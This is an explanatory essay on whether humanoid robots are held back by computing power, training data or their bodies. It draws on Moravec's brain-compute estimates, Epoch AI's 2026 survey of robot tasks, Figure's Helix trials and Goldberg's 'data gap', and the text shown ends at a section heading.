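# What limits humanlike robots: computing power, training data or the body

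## What the question asks, and how to find the limiting factor

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with two arms, a head that carries cameras, and legs or a wheeled base. Its makers want it to do the work people do now, in the same rooms. Most industrial robots repeat a scripted movement at a fixed station. Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics count reported in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

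Humanoid robots have improved fast but unevenly. In August 2026, one won a 100-metre final in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, well under the human record (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). Yet no robot can reliably take a load of washing from the basket to the ironing (Fung, *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, 2026).

Researchers and companies disagree about what holds humanlike robots back. Some blame a shortage of computing power, some a shortage of training data, and some the robot's body, meaning its motors, hands and sense of touch. Others think the learning methods make poor use of existing data and computers. Chips, datasets and machinery improve at different speeds, so any forecast of when robots will do a large share of physical work depends on which factor is the limit. The date depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper if computing power is the limit,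 but cheaper chips may barely bring it closer if the limit is data or the body.

### One action, from camera to finger

A learning robot has four working parts. Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot itself. A policy, a program that is now usually a trained neural network, turns those measurements into movement commands. An on-board computer runs the policy. Actuators, which are motors with their gearing or other devices that move a joint, carry out the commands. The body consists of the frame, actuators, hands, sensors and battery, but not the computer.

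Helix, a policy that the Californian company Figure released for its humanoids in February 2025, shows how the parts work together. Suppose someone asks the robot to pick up a cup. Cameras supply images, and sensors measure how far each joint has bent. The images and the request go to the larger of Helix's two networks, which has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). This network condenses them into a string of numbers that encodes what to do, and it updates the string seven to nine times a second, according to *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a teaching page from VIPS. The smaller network, which has 80 million parameters, combines the string with the newest images and joint readings. It sends commands to the arms, torso, head and fingers 200 times a second, according to Figure's announcement, *Helix*, or about 25 times for each update from the larger network.

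As the arm moves towards the cup, the smaller network keeps correcting its path, because motors never follow a command exactly and the cup may be a little to one side of where the images suggested. When the hand closes, the fingers may hide the cup from the head cameras. Figure's later version adds cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single network that takes in all these readings and drives every joint, including the legs. A separate layer keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments running in parallel.

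Suppose the cup falls. The spill looks the same to an onlooker whatever the cause. The cameras may have missed the rim, or the policy may never have been trained on a glass cup. The computer may have been too slow to make a correction in time, or the fingers may have lacked the strength or touch sensing to hold on.

Computing power here includes both training compute and on-board compute. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce the policy, counted in FLOP (single operations, such as one multiplication). Developers use it before the robot moves, usually in a data centre, and the robot's size and battery don't limit it. On-board compute is the arithmetic per second available while the robot acts, from a computer it carries, so it is limited by weight, heat and battery charge. Helix's training drew on about 500 hours of recorded teleoperation, in which a person controls the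 robot remotely. Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix*, a summary of Figure's write-up, reports that the finished policy runs on two graphics processors inside the robot.

The two kinds of compute can run short separately. A company with an enormous data centre may train a network too large for the robot to run fast enough for balance or grasping. A fast processor on the robot helps little if the policy had too little training. Neither kind of compute supplies missing hardware, such as a touch sensor in a finger.

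### When a constraint binds

Development economists have a similar problem. A poor country may lack capital, schools, roads and reliable courts, and its government cannot fix everything at once. Rodrik's *Diagnostics Before Prescription* describes a method he developed with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco. It rests on the premise that "not all constraints bind equally" and that the practical course is to find the most serious one. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out what a persuasive diagnosis needs. For robots, the binding constraint is the input that would raise performance most if it alone were increased.

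An example with invented scores shows what the definition implies. Suppose a robot scores 80 for compute, 30 for data and 60 for the quality of its body. Under one rule, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe, and performance equals the lowest score. Under another, the inputs can partly replace one another, and performance equals the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

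| Compute, data, body | Performance if the smallest input decides | Performance if inputs can replace one another |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 30, 60 (start) | 30 | 52.4 |
| 90, 30, 60 (more compute) | 30 | 54.5 |
| 80, 40, 60 (more data) | 40 | 57.7 |
| 80, 30, 70 (better body) | 30 | 55.2 |

If the smallest input determines the result, only more data improves it, and spending on compute or the body has no effect. Once data passes 60, the body becomes the smallest input, and adding more data no longer helps.

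If inputs can replace one another, each of them matters to some degree. Ten more units of data still add the most, 5.3 points compared with 2.1 for ten units of compute. But if a unit of compute costs a quarter as much as a unit of data, the price of ten units of data buys forty of compute, which raises performance to 60.0 and makes compute the better purchase. Doubling any one of the three inputs gives the same gain of 26%. A claim that data or compute "is the bottleneck" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether the comparison is per unit, per doubling or per dollar, and much of the disagreement about robots depends on which comparison is used.

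Real robots fall somewhere between the two rules. The roboticist Benjie Holson expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require sensors that measure force. He recounts in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that engineers at the startup Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. The extra data made up for sensors the robot's body lacked. But Holson estimates that each step towards coping with a different table, different lighting or a different sock takes about ten times as much data as the step before.

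Learning methods determine how much the other scores contribute to performance, so they don't fit into the table as a fourth score. If a new method learned twice as much from each demonstration, 30 units of data would be as useful as 60 were before, and under the smallest-input rule performance would double. An engineer could correctly say either that the new method fixed a data shortage or that the old method wasted data.

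### Three tests

In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani use four principles of differential diagnosis to check whether a lack of skills is what limits a country's growth. Differential diagnosis is a medical term for telling apart causes that produce the same symptoms. Three similar tests suit robots.

The idle test checks whether a resource is available but unused, since an idle resource is unlikely to be the scarce one. Robot bodies are an obvious candidate. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Yet the research firm Counterpoint estimates, in the same article, that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or projects that collect training data. Customers seem to be able to buy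 bodies but have trouble finding ordinary work for them. This is at most suggestive evidence that bodies aren't the limiting factor, because a robot that can dance may still lack the hands to do laundry, and suitable bodies could be scarce even if others sit unused.

The addition test is to add more of one resource, change nothing else, and see whether performance improves. Figure ran something close to it in September 2026 with a newer policy, Helix 2.5. Robots tried to tidy a living room, fold and put away towels, and make a bed in 30 homes that were not used in their training. One version of the policy had first been trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks, and the other had not. Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same, Market Business News reports, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole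 task. The version trained on the videos succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for the other. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for the stronger version and a success rate of 8.3% for the weaker one.

The effect is large, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures that no outside researchers have reviewed. The comparison also probably raised training compute along with data, because training on extra video takes extra computation. A cleaner experiment would train the weaker version with as much compute as the stronger one, using only the data it already had.

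The swap test consists of replacing one part and checking whether the failure goes away. The most informative swap is to put a person at the controls in place of the policy. If the robot then does the job, its body was good enough and the policy was at fault. If the person also fails, the likely causes are the hands, motors, sensors or remote-control equipment. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) considers it fairly clear that people were controlling them, and concludes that the robots' hardware was capable of tending bar but their software was not.

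Researchers can also swap one controller for another. Anthropic first had general-purpose language models steer a robot arm directly, then had them supervise a vision-language-action model, which is a model trained on images and text and then trained further to output robot movements. The language models did far better as supervisors. The vision-language-action model did better still without them, except on some tasks it could not do alone.

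A swap identifies the faulty part but not the resource it lacks. When a person succeeds where the policy fails, the policy may have had too few demonstrations, too little training compute or an inefficient learning method. Telling these causes apart requires addition tests.

### Where robots stand in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), published in February by the research group Epoch AI, is the broadest recent survey of what robots can do. It rates 14 tasks, each by the robot that did it best, humanoid or not, and counts only autonomous robots, which perceive, decide and act without human control. The tasks fall into five classes, from "early research stage", where robots have managed only fragments of the task, to "production deployment", where robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value. Eight of the 14 tasks appear below.

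| Task | Readiness | Speed compared with a person | Transfer to new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites under water | Production | No direct comparison | Works in uncontrolled waters |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in a space arranged around the robot |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Wheeled robots reach about 7 km/h | Small zones in a few cities |
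| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | About 5 times slower on towels, 10 or more on jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | About 4 times slower | None shown |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Some tidying and wiping in new homes |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in the lab | 3 to 5 times slower | None shown |
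| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | No robot has done the whole task | None shown |

All three navigation tasks in the survey have reached pilot or production use. Of the 11 tasks that centre on manipulation, the handling of objects, only warehouse picking has reached that stage. Narrow versions of some others do earn money. For example, robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, though towels are uniform, unlike a family's washing.

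Rivière and Denain explain the split by how much error each kind of task allows. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and policies that learn it in simulation transfer to physical robots more reliably. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, made a similar point about dancing when he told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." By contrast, a bag of crisps or a pillow changes shape when a hand grips it. Warehouse picking succeeds partly because operators can lay out the building to suit the robot, which nobody will do with a home.

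Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain don't think this is the main obstacle, since a robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed still does five hours of a person's work, and a household robot can work slowly while its owner is out. They worry more about transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks absent from the training data. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers have tuned to one task in one setting, and the survey recommends assuming no transfer unless someone has shown it. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions, but even there nobody has tested ordinary variations such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate.

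At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the company Galbot take boxes off a shelf and drop them into a chute, at around 40 seconds an item (Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast). Because the robot's skills didn't transfer to new products, Galbot had to train it again each time the warehouse stocked one.

Robots become much less reliable as jobs get longer. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, whereas Physical Intelligence's robot managed 52% on a set of chores that Holson devised. Part of the drop occurs because failures compound. If each step of a chore works 95% of the time, and the robot cannot recover from a failed step, a ten-step chore works about 60% of the time. Simulated tests show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*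 (2026) puts the best method at 89.4% on a benchmark of 18 short manipulation tasks. In a 2025 competition built on long household activities, the winning team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. The homes in that competition were simulated, although the report's summary calls the tasks "real household tasks".

Figure's September trial is the clearest advance on the evidence from February because it tested whole chores in unfamiliar homes, where that evidence was thinnest. The robot still failed in 44% of attempts. In factories, Figure's previous model spent ten months of 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, behind additional safety barriers. Home robots rely on people more openly. The company 1X is taking pre-orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and Market Business News reports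 that owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise it for unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

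## The case for computing power: Moravec's estimate

Machines have reasoned well but handled objects badly since robotics research began. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and mechanical arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that the reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

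Hans Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford in those years and later moved to Carnegie Mellon University. He concluded that the computers were far too slow for the job. Over the next three decades he developed an estimate of how much computing a humanlike robot needs and forecast when it would become affordable. The estimate covers the computing a robot needs on board to operate, not the computing needed to train it.

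### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is difficult or impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox, although Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and others made the same observation at around the same time. By 1991, for example, Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the only machines then available for moving the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

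Moravec explains the pattern by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, though they had no basis for comparison until computers existed. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) gives the example of longhand arithmetic, in which tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. If the same neurons were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, they would be a million times faster than an early computer.

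Moravec attributes the paradox to how much computation different tasks require. In 1991 he rated the average computer a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception and movement. Early AI researchers had judged computers by arithmetic, where one machine did the work of thousands of clerks, and many assumed that such a machine was fast enough for any task.

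The paradox fits other explanations just as well. Evolution may have given the brain knowledge as well as processing power. Moravec writes that a robot needs people's instinctive knowledge of how hard to throw a stone or when a height is dangerous, and that this knowledge took millions of years to acquire. Someone who accepts his whole evolutionary account can still conclude that robots are limited by a lack of data from experience. Moravec's case for computing power therefore also depends on an estimate of how much computation the brain does and on evidence that robots improve as their computers approach that amount.

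### From the retina to the whole brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand its function unusually well, and robot vision programs do something similar. This makes it possible to estimate how much computing would replace the retina without first working out how each neuron operates.

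Moravec calculated his estimate by multiplying up from the roughly one million nerve fibres that leave the retina. Each fibre signals an edge (a boundary between light and dark) or a movement in one small patch of the image.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edge or motion detections in one image | 1 million | |
| Computer instructions for each detection | 100 | 100 million instructions per image |
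| Images per second | 10 | 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS |
| Size of the brain compared with the retina | 100,000 times | 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second |

MIPS stands for million instructions per second, where one instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers. Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his experience writing efficient vision software. His later articles count only the layer of the retina that processes images, which weighs about 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounds this up to the same 100 million.

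A computer of this speed probably could not simulate a brain neuron by neuron, because 100 million MIPS shared among 100 billion neurons leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec instead assumes efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. He also assumes that robots need not learn everything themselves, because large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would process the training data and copy the result into every robot. Companies now build robot policies in much this way, but the retina comparison gives no estimate of the training compute.

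Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power has risen over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, which gave about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His estimate for the retina itself stayed at about a billion operations per second, so the last tenfold rise came from the change in scaling method.

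### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec uses historical evidence to argue that slow computers held robots back. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs in 1990 still ran at about 1 MIPS because research budgets had fallen as fast as computers got cheaper. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Using a supercomputer to drive a vehicle would also have made no commercial sense, since it would have replaced a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour with computer time that cost at least $500 an hour (Moravec, 2003, *Robots, After All*).

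Many AI researchers saw no need for faster computers. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were sufficient and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. A 1976 note filed under McCarthy's initials, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec grants that existing computers might seem sufficient for reasoning but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

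After 1990 the price of a research computer stopped falling and its power rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994, 500 by 1998 and 1,000 by 2000. Robots improved as computers became more powerful. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot controlled by a 1-MIPS mainframe, needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles, and its map of the route had only a few dozen points. By 2000 Moravec's laboratory could use a 1,000-MIPS desktop computer to build a nearly photographic three-dimensional map of a room from about 100,000 distance measurements.

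Moravec estimates how much computing power different visual abilities require. Following a white line takes 1 MIPS, following a road takes 100, a coarse three-dimensional sense of space takes 1,000, and finding objects in clutter takes 10,000. The last of these is the best evidence for his view, because programs could already find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, but took about an hour. They worked but ran a thousand times too slowly, so they needed a faster computer.

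Software and sensors also improved in the 1990s. In 1992 Moravec found programming tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps a hundredfold, equal to nearly seven years of progress in computers that doubled in power annually. He also credits a German laser scanner, which is part of the robot's body, with greatly improving two-dimensional maps. The estimate for road-following also looks too high, since Navlab V, the vehicle that steered itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States in 1995, used a 25-MIPS laptop. Faster computers may still deserve most of the credit, because even the more efficient three-dimensional maps needed 1,000 MIPS to keep up with a robot at walking pace. But it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much each improvement contributed.

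### Whose computers drive progress?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked which computers Moravec thought progress depended on. If it depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine any researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how powerful that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some laboratories had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

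Moravec answered that AI as a whole never had enough money for a serious supercomputer. During a sabbatical in 1992, he had tried to run his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors lost so much time exchanging data that the machine never gave him more than about 40 MIPS, and his desktop workstation already gave him 20. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have multiplied their power a hundredfold and put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to cost the field 90% of its funding.

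Hanson pointed out that if computing power was all that mattered, a concentrated 10% would still beat a dispersed 100%. Moravec then used a simple model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, human-level AI arrives in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the others' computers brings it forward to year 19. Keeping only ten, with a $10 million machine each, brings it forward to year 14, provided those ten can make all the discoveries the thousand would have made.

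Moravec thought they could not, because many advances depend on luck and luck depends on the number of attempts. He also conceded that if a few researchers were given enormous computers overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". So in his model progress depends on both researchers and computing power, and computing power sets the pace because there are already many researchers. Hanson replied that a complete model would need a formula for how researchers and computers combine to produce successful trials, but nobody in the exchange supplied one.

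His other objection, which bears more directly on robots, is that Moravec took his examples of success from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected computer speed to limit them, and had chosen problems where they thought the program's store of knowledge was the limit. Moravec's examples would then come from the fields where his claim was most likely to hold. Moravec replied that human intuition requires trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether faster computers would provide that knowledge, Moravec said that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. He thereby conceded a good deal to those who think data is the scarce input.

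### Chess as a check on the estimate

Moravec also compared brains with computers using Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov, whose brain evolved for other purposes, could apply a thirtieth of its power to chess. On that assumption, the two applied about the same computing power to the game, and the retina estimate looks about right.

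The check is weak because nobody has measured whether Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brain's power to play chess. He would have used about a third of it under the earlier estimate of 10^13 operations per second, and one part in three thousand under an estimate of 10^16. Either fraction would sound reasonable for an activity as unusual as chess.

The history of computer chess supports his broader claim better. Sponsors lent chess programmers the fastest machines available, so their programs were not limited to 1 MIPS, and they improved from hopeless in the 1950s to world champion in 40 years. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. But a chess program can work out the exact result of any move from the rules. Because a robot has no such rules for squeezing a pillow or a bag of crisps, more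 computing power does not automatically enable it to predict what will happen.

### Four generations of robot

Moravec used his scale of computing power to derive a series of "universal robots", general-purpose machines matched to animals of increasing brain size. The first generation would run fixed programs for almost any simple chore. The second would learn from reward and punishment, the third would rehearse tasks in simulation, and the fourth would reason abstractly.

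| Generation | Computing power (2003 version) | Date forecast in 1991 | Date forecast in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard: fixed programs for simple chores | 10,000 MIPS | 2000–2010 | By 2020 |
| Mouse: learns from reward and punishment | 300,000 MIPS | 2010–2020 | About 2033 |
| Monkey: rehearses in simulation | 10 million MIPS | 2020–2030 | About 2043 |
| Human: abstract reasoning | 300 million MIPS | 2030–2040 | By about 2053 |

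Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* put the first generation at 2010 and human-level robots at 2040. An updated version, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), kept both dates but raised the computing power required. In 1999 Moravec thought 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with a guppy's brain, would guide mobile robots reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. By 2008 home computers had reached 10,000 MIPS, and the requirement had risen to 10,000 as well. If the threshold rises whenever computers reach it, the claim that abilities arrive with computing power can't be refuted by the historical record.

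Moravec's forecasts for navigation were fairly accurate. In his talk *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, he expected a mass-market vacuum cleaner by 2010 that would map a home, plan its own routes and empty its own dust bag. Such machines are now ordinary products, though they arrived later than he expected. Seegrid, a company he co-founded, had sold its first dozen warehouse vehicles by late 2007. Using about 5,000 MIPS of computing power, they could follow a route after being guided through it once.

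Moravec's forecast for chores was wrong. There was no robot that could do almost any simple household job by 2010, or even by 2020, and Figure's robots still failed often in unfamiliar homes in 2026. He also got the order of the generations wrong. Engineers now train robots by reward in simulated worlds, which he expected only at the mouse and monkey stages, but those robots still can't do chores as dependably as he expected at the lizard stage.

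One reason may be that Moravec was confident in robots' bodies. In 1991 he pointed to a three-fingered hand at MIT that could hold eggs and bolts and manipulate a string, and to a vision system that could find a part in a jumble. Both worked slowly, and he inferred that they needed a computer about a thousand times faster. In 1999 he wrote that arms adequate for manual work already existed, "as the industrial robots attest". But industrial robots do scripted work, which is a poor test of whether a hand is good enough for a kitchen.

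Moravec said it would count against his view if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill. Brains would then have to have a fundamental ability that computers lack. Nvidia rates its Jetson Thor robot computer at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, nominally 20 times his estimate. But these operations use very short numbers and are worth less than general instructions, and Moravec never claimed that the software would arrive as soon as the hardware did. Because his test has no deadline, he can always attribute a failure to unwritten software.

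### How far to trust the brain estimate

Anders Sandberg, who commented in the same exchange as Hanson, doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. He argued that the retina is heavily optimised by evolution, unusually regular and necessarily flat, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his figure could be too high if the retina, which must be thin and transparent, packs in more computation than other tissue, or too low if tissue without that constraint has evolved better designs.

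They also disagreed about how to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. Sandberg preferred to count neurons, of which the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but his ratio would actually reduce it to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that one large neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of 50 small ones, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of tissue.

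Brain size is only a loose guide to ability. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, so by Moravec's method, matching it would take about three times as much computing power. Moravec could reply that size is necessary but not sufficient. Another critic, Włodzisław Duch, objected that speed is only one condition for intelligence. He noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that performed enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, but little came of it. Moravec then asked him whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence with a brain a thousand times smaller.

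Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares several kinds of estimates, including ones that scale up from the retina. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, but he warns that this software may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP per second is needed at under 10%.

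| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Switching operations (Moravec, 1970s) | 10^12 |
| Retina, scaled by neuron count (Moravec, 1980s) | 10^13 |
| Retina, scaled by volume (Moravec, 1990s) | 10^14 |
| Signals between groups of cortical neurons (Sandberg, 1998) | 10^16 |
| Several methods, probably enough (Carlsmith, 2020) | 10^15 |
| Several methods, under 10% chance of needing more (Carlsmith, 2020) | 10^21 |

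An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but Moravec's figure is within about a factor of ten of Carlsmith's main one. If computing power doubles every year, as it did in the 1990s, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by only a little over three years. A true requirement of 10^21 would shift it by 23 years, and by more if progress in chips slows.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

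Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave the compute view its best-known general form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He sees the same pattern across 70 years of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first but later limits the program. General methods eventually overtake such programs because they can use ever cheaper computing. Sutton singles out learning and search, which explores many possible actions. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

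Moravec was mainly concerned with the computer a robot carries, and treated training as something a factory could do in advance, whereas much of Sutton's evidence concerns the computing power used for training. Sutton's evidence also comes from fields where training data was easy to get. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and developers of speech and vision systems could draw on large stores of recordings and photographs. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movements and forces for a general learning method to learn from.

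Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Successful vision networks relied on a structure that people had designed to recognise an object anywhere in the image. They also needed vastly more examples than a person does, which suggested to Brooks that the method was missing something. He added that large-scale computing is expensive and uses a lot of energy, and that chips were no longer improving as fast as they once had.

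Part of this reply now looks wrong. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) showed that networks with much less built-in structure could match or beat the older designs at recognising images, but only after training on very large collections of pictures. They did worse when the collection was smaller. For robots, which have little data, that result supports Brooks as much as Sutton, because the less structure people design in, the more examples the network needs.

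Nvidia is probably the company closest to the view that computing power limits humanlike robots. It says robotics needs three computers: one to train the policy, one to simulate the world and one to run inside the robot. Nvidia sells all three, so it has an obvious interest in describing robotics this way. There may well be room to use more compute, since robot policies use far less training compute than the largest language models, according to Epoch AI's comparison. But Nvidia promotes the simulation computer largely as a way to generate practice and training examples that robots haven't collected in the physical world, so its argument for more computing power is partly an argument that robots need more data.

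## The case for data: the shortage of robot experience

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had a similar reason to record what a robot's motors do while it folds a towel. Understanding AI reports that most roboticists expect a general-purpose robot to need a record of everyday tasks on the scale of the internet. If they are right, more computing power will help little until robots have more data to learn from.

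### What a robot learns from

A training example for a robot is usually a recording of someone doing a task. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a common way to use one, which engineers call behavioural cloning. A neural network, called the policy, receives the camera images and joint positions from one moment of the recording and predicts the robot's next movement. The training program compares the prediction with the movement the person made, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

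*FineART* (2026) describes one such collection, 1,718 hours of recordings of a teleoperated two-armed robot working at a table. Four cameras take 30 images a second, one from above, one from a low angle and one from each wrist, while sensors log the state of the joints 300 times a second. The recordings average about two and a half minutes. People write a description of each one, and another team checks a sample of the descriptions.

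Many recordings contain no force or touch readings. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, lists some exceptions. Baihu-VTouch has more than 1,000 hours of recordings with touch readings, but LET-Dex-Dataset, which adds force and torque, has only 20 hours.

Text needs much less preparation than robot data. A training program can cut a passage at any point and have the model predict what comes next, so one passage supplies many examples with the correct answers. A video of someone cooking, however, shows what happened but not how hard the fingers pressed or which motor commands would make a robot's arm do the same. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *EgoDex* that no internet-scale collection of data exists for dexterous manipulation (skilled work with the hands).

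### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, estimated the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an August 2025 editorial for Science Robotics. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

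Goldberg cites a post on X by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, for the conversion. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, reads about 126 million words a year. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a year's reading is about 168 million tokens, and 100,000 years' reading is about 17 trillion. Potter puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens.

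The size of the gap depends on which language model is the target. GPT-3, which was good enough for some paid work such as writing advertisements, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,800 years of reading by the same calculation. A company that wanted only the robot equivalent of GPT-3 would face a gap about 55 times smaller.

The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot recording. A recording contains far more raw data, but much of it is repetitive, since consecutive images are nearly identical. A vision-language-action model has also already learned from text and images, so it only has to learn the rest from robot data.

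The least certain assumption is that robots will learn about as much from each hour of data as language models do. Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, made this assumption explicitly in November 2026. He estimated that useful robots might need 1 billion hours of data, or about 114,000 years, according to Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026). His figure is close to Goldberg's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both are based on comparisons with language models.

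### The gap in 2026

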